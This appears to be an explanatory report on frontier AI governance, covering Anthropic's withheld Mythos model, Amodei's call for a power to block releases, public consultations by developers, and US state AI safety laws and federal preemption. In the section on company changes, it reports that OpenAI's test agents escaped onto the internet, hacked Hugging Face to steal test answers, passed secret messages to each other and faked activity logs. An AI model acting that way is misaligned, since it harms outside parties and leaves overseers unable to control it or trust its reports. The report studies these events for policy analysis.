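Publishing a model like Mythos would help both attackers and defenders, but attackers can act on software flaws faster. Axios reports that Mythos needed 31 minutes to write a working attack on a flaw that was already public. A defender has to confirm the flaw, write a patch, test it and persuade people to install it, and Anthropic says this work is now the bottleneck. Withholding the model therefore helps defenders most in the first months, and less as patches spread. The programme's best-known result is that it had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June. That figure doesn't include how many were fixed, so it doesn't show how much of the head start defenders used.

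It is also unclear how long the head start lasted. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. That would be between December 2026 and June 2027, or 8 to 14 months after the April announcement. By June, OpenAI was limiting unrestricted use of its own cyber-capable models to vetted users, which suggests that at least one rival was not far behind.

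No one seems to have published a test showing when an open-weights model first matched Mythos Preview. The closest evidence is that Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the findings in the Amazon report. Its developer, Moonshot AI, is a Chinese company that usually publishes its models' weights. The findings were minor, so reproducing them shows only that the ability to do the easiest part of the work had already spread.

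### Amodei's case for a power to block releases

A limit that only one company adopts stops protecting people once other companies catch up. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for binding rules on every frontier developer. He had previously favoured transparency, and Anthropic had supported state laws requiring it. He cites the Collingridge dilemma to explain his earlier position, saying that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules would probably have missed them. In his view, Mythos Preview has made the cybersecurity dangers clear, and the biological ones may soon become clear too.

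He bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. A developer whose model exceeds a threshold of computing power would have to let a qualified outsider test it for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects. Developers would also have to protect their weights from theft and promptly report serious incidents.

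| | Executive order, 2 June | Directive, 12 June | Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory | No | Yes | Yes, above a threshold of computing power |
| Danger covered | Cyber abilities | A bypass of Fable 5's cyber safeguards | Four named risks |
| Who assesses the model | National Security Agency, with other agencies | Government officials | Independent testers or an agency |
| Power to stop a release | None | Used against two models | Yes, after an outside assessment |
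| Check on arbitrary use | Participation is voluntary | None that Anthropic could identify | Promised, but not spelled out |

The last row matters because of Anthropic's dispute with the government. The company had asked for a power to block unsafe models, then objected when officials used a similar power without stating a reason or following a public process. That position is consistent, but it depends heavily on protections against favouritism, which Amodei mentions in half a sentence. A government that has quarrelled with a developer could misuse a testing law too.

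Amodei also rejects the popular industry view that AI's unpopularity calls for "better marketing". He writes that people worry because the risks are real, and that their concern is democratic accountability working as it should. The rest of the essay covers job losses, faster drug approval, civil liberties and an alliance of democracies that would share chips and deny them to adversaries.

A common objection to rules like these is that they favour established companies. Suppose testing a model costs $20 million (an invented figure). A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of it on testing, while a newcomer with $100 million would spend a fifth. The computing threshold exempts small developers only until they try to compete at the frontier, where competition would matter most. Large companies could also write the standards. Anthropic is already drafting a common scale for the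 severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

Lawmakers could deal with much of this by charging fees in proportion to revenue, setting deadlines for the tests and keeping developers from choosing their own examiners. Amodei partly anticipates the problem of useless paperwork. He admits that requirements that hardly mattered could take up 95% of the effort of following Anthropic's own voluntary rules.

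Amodei wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model, but nobody can reverse the release of open weights. A regulator would have to be far more certain that an open-weights model was safe before approving it, which would put its developers at a disadvantage even if the tests were free and fair.

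## Public consultations run by AI developers

Amodei wants governments to have the power to stop a dangerous model. AI developers have also consulted the public directly, and OpenAI now lists "democratization" first among its five principles. OpenAI and Anthropic have asked more than 130,000 people for their views since 2023, but neither company had to follow those views for any model it sells.

### OpenAI's grants, 2023–24

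In May 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit arm offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in democratically deciding what rules AI systems should follow. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group of people exchange opinions, deliberate and "ultimately decide on an outcome". The experiments were not designed to fully meet this definition, because OpenAI did not intend the results to be binding, "at least for now".

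Teams could write their own questions or pick from OpenAI's list. The listed questions were about when a chatbot should give medical, financial or legal advice, how far it should adapt to a user's tastes, and when it should offer emotional support. The question of emotional support became urgent two years later with GPT-4o, when OpenAI consulted doctors, but not users, before rerouting emotional conversations.

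Nearly 1,000 teams applied for OpenAI's grants, and a committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts picked ten. Each team had to involve at least 500 people. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), one team gave participants voting tokens to spread across statements to show how strongly they felt. Another, Collective Dialogues, looked for policies that rival groups could all accept. Its American participants produced guidelines, including some on vaccine information, that each had over 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

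Every Collective Dialogues session also included a few people who thought it wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason, and the majority outvoted them. A safety limit can therefore win a fair vote and still anger a small group. Many teams found that opinions changed often, even from day to day, and some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others. When OpenAI published these results, it announced no changes to its models, but it set up a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into future ones.

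### Anthropic's public constitution, 2023

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, a written set of principles. In the original method, an AI grader compares two possible answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and training then makes similar answers more likely. Anthropic's staff had written the principles, but in 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in technology, tried letting other people write them.

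*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how a survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and geography. The researchers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI because participants in pilot runs had been confused. They didn't expect this to bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT. But participants had to have recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, a much stricter requirement than having heard of ChatGPT.

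Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and after 30 votes they could add their own. They proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything irrelevant or technically infeasible.

Software then sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the two groups' agreement rates and kept the statement if the product was at least about 0.723. The table applies that rule to three invented statements, with groups of 700 and 300 people.

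| Statement | Large group agrees | Small group agrees | Plain average | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 69% | 0.18 | Rejected |
| B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.64 | Rejected |
| C | 90% | 85% | 88.5% | 0.77 | Accepted |

Under a plain average, statement A passes easily, because 690 of the 1,000 people like it. It fails under multiplication, because no statement can reach 0.723 if fewer than 72.3% of either group agree. The smaller group could therefore block any statement, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) isn't quite right to describe the process as a kind of majority rule. This protection covers only the groups that the software finds, so it wouldn't help a minority scattered across both groups.

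The cut-off had no democratic justification either, since the researchers chose it to give the public constitution 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. Chance probably also decided some of the close cases. If participants spread their votes evenly, each statement got about 140, with perhaps 50 from the smaller group. An agreement rate of 80% among 50 people has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

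A rule that requires agreement across groups selects principles that hardly anyone minds. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* gives two statements that failed because the groups disagreed. One put the common good ahead of individual rights, and the other put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Leaving out both did not settle the dispute, and any safety limit that one group strongly disliked would also have failed.

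About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people. Anthropic trained one small model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why the landing was real, while the model trained on Anthropic's principles refused to answer. But the public's model declined to answer political opinion questions more often.

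Both were research models, and neither replaced the Claude that customers used. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it replaced the whole list of principles with what *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* describes as a 79-page document. Anthropic said it had sought feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but did not mention a public vote.

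### OpenAI's Model Spec, 2025

The Model Spec is OpenAI's equivalent of a constitution, a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports an attempt to compare the Spec with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English.

Participants didn't read the Spec. OpenAI chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, and each participant ranked four possible answers per prompt for 5 to 20 prompts and explained their rankings. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time, and disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

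The 80% is less impressive if OpenAI counted pairs of answers, as the design suggests, because a random ranking would then score 50%. OpenAI also acknowledged that the ranking model had learned from human preference data, which may have influenced how it read the Spec.

OpenAI turned disagreements into proposed changes using an automated search and a researcher who read the responses. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some changes, including one on political content. They put off or rejected others. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final wording matched what they had meant. It said it was less likely to adopt changes to the highest-ranking rules, so the public had the least influence over the firmest limits.

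LLMBase, a site that summarises AI news, lists two public preferences that OpenAI did not adopt: letting the model tailor political content and allowing erotica for adults. OpenAI had decent reasons, since participants judged single answers without weighing children's safety or emotional reliance, and nobody can see mass political manipulation in one conversation. But OpenAI could have raised these concerns with participants before asking them to choose.

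Two months later Altman promised adults erotica anyway, and the company then shelved the plan. OpenAI had evidence throughout of what its participants wanted, but that evidence doesn't seem to have affected either decision. OpenAI still says it is investing in collective alignment as a way for the public to give feedback.

### Surveys and interviews published in 2026

Anthropic's more recent exercises are much larger and require less of the public. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, the company invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview during one week in December 2025. A version of Claude interviewed 80,508 people in 70 languages about their hopes and fears, and Claude also sorted the answers. The result is a rich collection of stories from people who already used Claude and were willing to be interviewed by it.

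Anthropic (2026) published a survey of 51,993 Americans, including non-users, that YouGov conducted in November and December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. When asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 27% put slowing development for safety among their top three choices, while 47% chose making companies liable for harm. The 27% is well below the share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast, but here respondents had to choose between slowing development and other options.

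Other companies have tried deliberation, in which participants discuss a question before giving their views. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes a November 2025 event with 503 people from India and the United States. Meta ran it with Stanford University, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. The forum asked how people should use AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for them) and where agents would be most valuable, both useful questions for a company planning products.

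### What the companies did not ask

No developer has asked the public to decide whether to build AGI, how fast to proceed or when to release a model. Anthropic's survey mentioned slowing down, but only as an opinion for the company to consider.

In 2023 OpenAI limited its grants to model behaviour because it could test changes in behaviour by comparing two versions of a model. The same announcement said that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight". The Collective Intelligence Project, which moderated the public constitution exercise, removed some statements that went beyond behaviour, such as a proposal to keep AI from people with criminal records, because training a model on principles cannot control who opens an account.

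The choice of questions also protected the companies' plans. OpenAI's grants cost $1 million in total, and nothing the teams were likely to recommend would have delayed a product. A binding vote on a release date could have cost the company far more. There is a good reason not to give a sample of 1,000 people that power, since they have no obvious right to set the pace of AI for everyone else, but this doesn't justify leaving the decision to the company.

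The planner Sherry Arnstein complained in 1969 that officials used the word "participation" for anything from therapy to real control, and she arranged the possibilities on a ladder. Four degrees are enough here:

| Degree | What people can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Being heard | State views that the decider may ignore | Anthropic's interviews and survey |
| Advising | Influence specific proposals, which the decider may reject | OpenAI's Model Spec exercise; the Cambridge citizens' board |
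| Holding a veto | Stop what someone else wants to do | Austrian voters at Zwentendorf |
| Deciding | Choose the outcome and bind those who carry it out | No developer's exercise, for a model on sale |

The public constitution of 2023 is hard to classify as either advice or a decision. Participants nearly decided one model's principles, subject to the researchers' editing, but no customer ever used the model. Advice can carry great weight, as it did in Cambridge, where the council turned the board's recommendations into law. But voters could remove the councillors, and they have no such power over an AI developer.

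### Who can bind OpenAI and Anthropic

Binding power over both companies belongs mainly to their directors and to whoever appoints them. Under the restructuring OpenAI completed in October 2025, a charity called the OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove every director of the business, though it held only about 26% of the shares at the time, slightly less than Microsoft. A safety committee of the foundation's board can order the company to halt a release. But nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so the two are less separate than they appear.

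The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, allowed OpenAI's restructuring to go ahead on conditions. One condition requires the company's directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, on questions of safety and security. Because voters elect both attorneys general, their oversight is probably the closest thing to democratic control over OpenAI, but it is very indirect, and only people in those two states can vote for them.

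Formal power may not be enough in a crisis. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman. Almost all the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and within five days the company agreed to take him back. Most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

Anthropic relies on a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Its design lets them appoint a growing number of directors and eventually a majority. Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Investors also have informal power over any company that needs as much money as AI developers do.

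Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as is OpenAI's business. Their directors must balance profit against a stated public good. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors strike that balance, so members of the public cannot.

### Should people exposed to a risk have a say in it?

The case for giving the public more power rests on what philosophers call the all-affected principle. Applied to frontier AI, it goes roughly like this:

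1. People should have a say in decisions that expose them to serious risks they cannot avoid.
2. Building and releasing frontier AI exposes almost everyone to such risks.
3. A few companies now make those decisions, and most of the people exposed have no effective say.
4. Some workable procedure could give them one without doing more harm than good.

The conclusion is that the public should have a say in whether, how fast and on what terms companies build frontier AI.

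In 1974, Robert Nozick argued against a broader version of the first premise with the example of four men who propose to the same woman. Her choice may deeply affect all four, but none of them is entitled to a vote on it. Restricting the premise to serious, unavoidable risks avoids this objection, since her choice puts nobody in danger. The premise also supports giving each person a say but not a veto, because letting everyone veto every risk would block even ordinary projects such as building roads.

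The second premise depends on how dangerous the technology is. Someone who finds human extinction through AI far-fetched may still accept the premise because of cyberattacks, which can close a hospital whose patients have never used a chatbot. Anthropic would find it awkward to reject the premise, since it withheld Mythos Preview because of the risk of such attacks.

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich denies that AI in general needs the kind of democratic justification that a state's authority needs. He also argues that broad participation duplicates existing institutions, uses up resources in ways that create injustices, and can leave out moral problems that participants overlook. He would instead make existing government agencies more democratic.

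The point about authority is persuasive for much of what developers have consulted on. A person who dislikes ChatGPT's tone can use something else, so its tone doesn't need a public vote. The point is weaker for a model that could help someone attack a power grid, because switching chatbots would not protect anyone from the attack.

Another difficulty is that few citizens can judge whether a model is likely to deceive its testers. Advocates of consultation usually reply that estimating a risk is different from deciding whether to accept it. An engineer can estimate the chance of disaster, but her training doesn't equip her to decide how much danger other people should bear for faster medical progress. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, argues that technology companies, experts or politicians can't answer such questions alone. In practice the two tasks are hard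 to separate when experts disagree as widely as they do about AI. Many citizens might also prefer to leave the decision to independent experts, whom respondents to Anthropic's survey trusted much more than anyone else.

An American vote on AI would leave out most of the people exposed to the risk, and a restriction in one country might move development to another. *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) proposes an assembly drawn from the whole world. There is some evidence that deliberation works across borders. According to *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, ten European panels have brought together about 2,000 randomly selected citizens. But those panels advised institutions that could make law for the whole European Union, and no such institution exists for the world.

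*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) compares the AI race to a "stag hunt", in which hunters who cooperate catch a stag and eat well, but any hunter who doubts the others will chase a hare instead. Nobody needs to force the hunters to cooperate if each can trust the others to stay. On this view, countries need to verify that rivals are keeping to an agreed pace, and they need a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators whom developers bring in, and who apply the developers' own thresholds, wouldn't convince a rival government. Landemore and Tang think a citizens' assembly independent of companies and governments could help.

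The comparison works only if each government prefers a shared slowdown to winning. If Washington or Beijing would rather have the lead even when it trusts the other to hold back, assurance won't stop it from racing. An assembly could still make racing more embarrassing, but that would achieve much less.

Time is also a constraint, because a global assembly would probably need longer than the seven months Cambridge took. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* favours a worldwide process but concedes that there may not be time for one. DemocracyNext replies that deliberation might usefully slow decisions down, but this helps only if developers wait for the result. It would be more practical to have citizens decide in advance which dangers should block a release, and leave decisions about individual models to officials.

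Himmelreich's point about existing institutions applies most strongly to consultations run by companies. Legislatures can bind a developer that disagrees with them, and voters can remove the legislators. OpenAI itself described its 2023 grants as a complement to government regulation, not a substitute for it. However, in surveys by the Collective Intelligence Project, 58% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives.

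Legislatures also respond to what voters care about most. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters for a new group founded by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed. Voters in both parties wanted the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide the future of AI. But AI ranked last among the 13 issues in the poll, so a politician could conclude that it can wait. Members of a citizens' assembly would have to consider AI even if they had cared little about it before, but they would still need a legislature to put their answer into law.

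## State AI safety laws in the United States and the federal attempt to override them

Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier AI, so the binding American rules come from the states. California's legislature passed a strict bill in 2024, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, and a milder one in 2025, which he signed. New York and Illinois then passed their own laws. Since 2025 the Trump administration and some members of Congress have tried to override state AI laws, but Congress has not yet passed a statute that does so.

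### SB 1047 and the veto of 2024

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote Senate Bill 1047 to cover models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to assess whether a model could help cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. They would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), they would have needed a way to turn off any model they directly controlled. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the system.

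The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the bill, as did the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns of extreme risks (Engadget, *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*). OpenAI's leadership opposed it. Anthropic obtained amendments and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without quite endorsing it. The California Chamber of Commerce said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber, 2024). Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom opposing the bill and called its concerns "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

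Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 both had polls in their favour. Economic Security California Action, which co-sponsored the bill, protested the veto in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024). In the AI Policy Institute's polls of Californians that summer, between 59% and 70% supported the bill. A poll for the Chamber of Commerce found 28% in favour and 46% against, but its question mentioned a new state agency, small startups paying tens of millions of dollars in fines, and companies leaving California. The part about fines was misleading, since few small startups can spend $100 million on training a model. As in the national polls, the wording probably explains much of the gap, because few respondents would have read the bill.

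In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), the governor agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected to the bill's use of size and cost to determine which models to regulate. A small, specialised model might be just as dangerous yet fall outside the rules, which could give the public a "false sense of security". A large model would face strict standards even for basic tasks. He also noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California.

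This objection is hard to reconcile with the law Newsom signed a year later, which also applies only to models above a certain size and adds a revenue threshold that excludes still more developers. If small models are dangerous, the law should cover more companies. Newsom could reply that a badly placed threshold does less damage when the duties are light. But concern for the industry explains the difference between the two bills better than concern about small models does.

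### What California and New York passed instead

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise the state. Their report recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies manage the risks and disclose how they do it, and the government checks. Wiener rewrote a smaller bill, SB 53, along those lines, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The Governor of California's office (2025) said the law would "boost innovation and protect public safety".

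*California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the law's duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they identify dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, protect their model weights and use outside assessors. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model. Every three months, they must send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally, which matters because a company may use a model for months before the public sees it.

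Under SB 53, a company writes its own safety framework, and the state can fine the company for violating it. The law doesn't set a minimum level of safety for models, and the company can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The catastrophes the law addresses are single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or crime that an AI commits without supervision, or a model that escapes human control.

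New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on condition that lawmakers amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by a law firm, compares the two versions with SB 53, and adding SB 1047 shows what the states gave up:

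| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act as first signed (2025) | RAISE Act as amended (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers spending over $100 million in total on computing for frontier models | Same as SB 53 |
| Ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model | Yes | No | Yes | No |
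| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Only for staff who handle safety risks | Yes | No |
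| Largest fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Most of the duties that disappeared could have delayed or stopped a release. An auditor or a legal ban might have held up one of the new models that frontier developers were launching every few months, whereas a safety framework mostly describes work they were already doing. The fines fell too. Under SB 1047, the maximum for a first violation would have been at least $10 million. The maximum is now $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company with the main duties.

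Technology companies wanted most of these cuts. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying. Late amendments also narrowed its whistleblower protections, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The protections now cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

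*New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reports that Hochul proposed scaling back the bill after the industry lobbied against it. Her stated reason, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". This was a fair complaint about the ban on "unreasonable risk", which left developers to guess what a court would consider reasonable, but it is harder to see how it applies to the audit.

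SB 53 won supporters that SB 1047 had not. Anthropic endorsed it, and CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* also lists a large service workers' union and the state's independent oversight commission among its supporters. New York's amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and may become stricter, because it creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can write further rules and charge developers a fee to cover its costs.

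### What changed inside the companies

California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The law therefore did more to make these frameworks binding than to bring them into existence. A company that ignores its framework now risks a fine, which only the attorney general can sue to collect. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make vaguer ones. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on implementing the law, treats the frameworks' level of detail as one of the choices California still has to make.

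The incident-reporting rule worked poorly in its first public test. In mid-2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills got onto the internet without permission and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, in effect to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board where agents were leaving each other secret messages, and about 700 joined the attack. An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report.

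The threshold for reporting is very high. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require someone to be hurt or a catastrophe to have happened. A thief could copy a frontier model's weights without triggering a report, as long as nobody was injured as a result. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. It counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents in OpenAI's incident faked parts of their activity logs during a hacking test rather than a deception test, so there is at least an argument that the incident qualified.

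Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the hack. He has an interest in saying so, but the argument for audits is good. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, investigate only 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregular behaviour in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. An auditor that OpenAI was legally required to hire could have refused such conditions more easily. The shutdown rule might have helped less, because a company has to realise that something is wrong before it turns anything off.

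Companies' compliance is otherwise hard to judge. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state's first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027. Attorney General Rob Bonta has opened an investigation into the OpenAI hack.

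Defenders of the lighter approach argue that detailed rules would have become outdated. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. But SB 53's own definitions were in doubt within a year. The law requires an annual review of which models and developers it should cover, but not of its definition of a critical safety incident.

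Several of the people and companies involved have since changed position. OpenAI's leaders, who opposed SB 1047, called for a stronger SB 53 after the hack. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He had also signed laws to recognise independent bodies that check AI systems and to register AI auditors. But Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who wrote to Newsom in 2024, told Mission Local they had no regrets.

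The resulting recommendations go beyond SB 1047 in some respects. The governor's office announced them on 18 November in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set minimum safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order a company to shut down a model in an emergency, and limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. These are still proposals, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so another governor will decide whether to sign them into law.

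### The moratorium and the executive order

In 2025, before California passed SB 53, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to the federal budget bill. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, after objections from both parties and from Republican governors, who worried about child safety and states' rights (Addicting Info, *Who gets to regulate AI?*, 2026). The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass the ban in the Senate, also voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

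Later attempts to attach a ban to other bills also failed. In a November 2025 YouGov poll cited by Public Citizen, 57% of respondents opposed using the annual defence bill to block state AI laws and 19% supported it. Even among Trump voters, 43% opposed the plan and 25% supported it.

The administration then turned to methods that did not need Congress. Its *2025 AI Action Plan* (United States federal government, 2025), published three weeks after the Senate vote, told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when handing out AI-related money, though it also promised not to interfere with "prudent" state laws. President Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, was more aggressive. It had four main parts:

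- The attorney general would create a task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department would publish a list of burdensome state laws.
- States with "onerous" laws would lose access to some leftover federal money for broadband.
- White House advisers would draft a national law to override conflicting state ones.

An executive order can't cancel a state law. The Constitution places state law below federal statutes, treaties and the regulations that agencies write under powers Congress has given them. An executive order only directs the federal government. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, an AI safety law, eight days after President Trump signed the order targeting state AI laws.

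The order may still have worked as a threat. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination in areas such as hiring and lending, and the Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the law would in effect force companies to consider race and sex. (Musk had publicly supported SB 1047 in 2024, though that bill dealt with a different danger.) On 14 May, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced its law with a narrower one, which mainly requires companies to tell people when software has helped make an important decision about them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new law dropped many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The lawsuit doesn't fully explain the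 change, because the industry had been attacking the original law for two years and the state had already delayed it.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a statement saying that federal rules could override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission had no power to do this.

### One national rule or fifty

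The White House published a framework on 20 March 2026 asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" rather than "fifty discordant ones" (White House, 2026). Under this proposal, states could still enforce general laws against fraud and child abuse, decide where data centres go, and set rules for their own use of AI. But they could not regulate AI development or penalise a developer for what someone else did with its model.

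There is a serious democratic argument for overriding state AI laws. A company is unlikely to train one model for California and another for Texas, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rules for the whole country, including people who can't vote there. Supporters of national rules also point out that complying with many different laws is expensive, particularly for small companies, and that any time American developers lose could help China catch up. The federal government also has classified intelligence about cyberattacks and weapons that no state agency can match.

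The complaint that companies face fifty different sets of rules is weaker for frontier AI than for other uses of AI. States have passed hundreds of laws on subjects from deepfakes to hiring, and a nationwide company may struggle to follow them all. But New York copied much of its frontier law from California's SB 53, and the law firm Cooley thinks a company can use largely the same compliance programme for both. SB 53 also lets developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's if California has approved it as equivalent. California's legislators accept a version of the complaint within the state, since SB 53 stops cities and counties from adopting their own rules on catastrophic risks from frontier AI, as Cambridge, Massachusetts, did for recombinant DNA research.

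The argument about China is also weak against the laws now in force, because writing reports and publishing a framework take little of a frontier developer's time or money. It is stronger against the powers Newsom's advisers have proposed. An order to shut down a leading American model, or a cap on using AI to develop AI, could set back American progress, and China would not have to follow either.

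Supporters of state laws reply that Congress has had years to act and has not. Even as he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially without action by Congress. The White House framework would stop states from regulating AI development, but it wouldn't require developers to publish safety frameworks or report incidents to anyone. The White House also opposes creating a new federal regulator, though it asks Congress to make sure that national security agencies understand frontier models.

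States can also try out rules that Congress later copies. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that Congress write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law before pre-empting state law. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) calls this "reverse federalism". OpenAI would then have a single federal rule to follow, based on laws that its industry had already helped to weaken.

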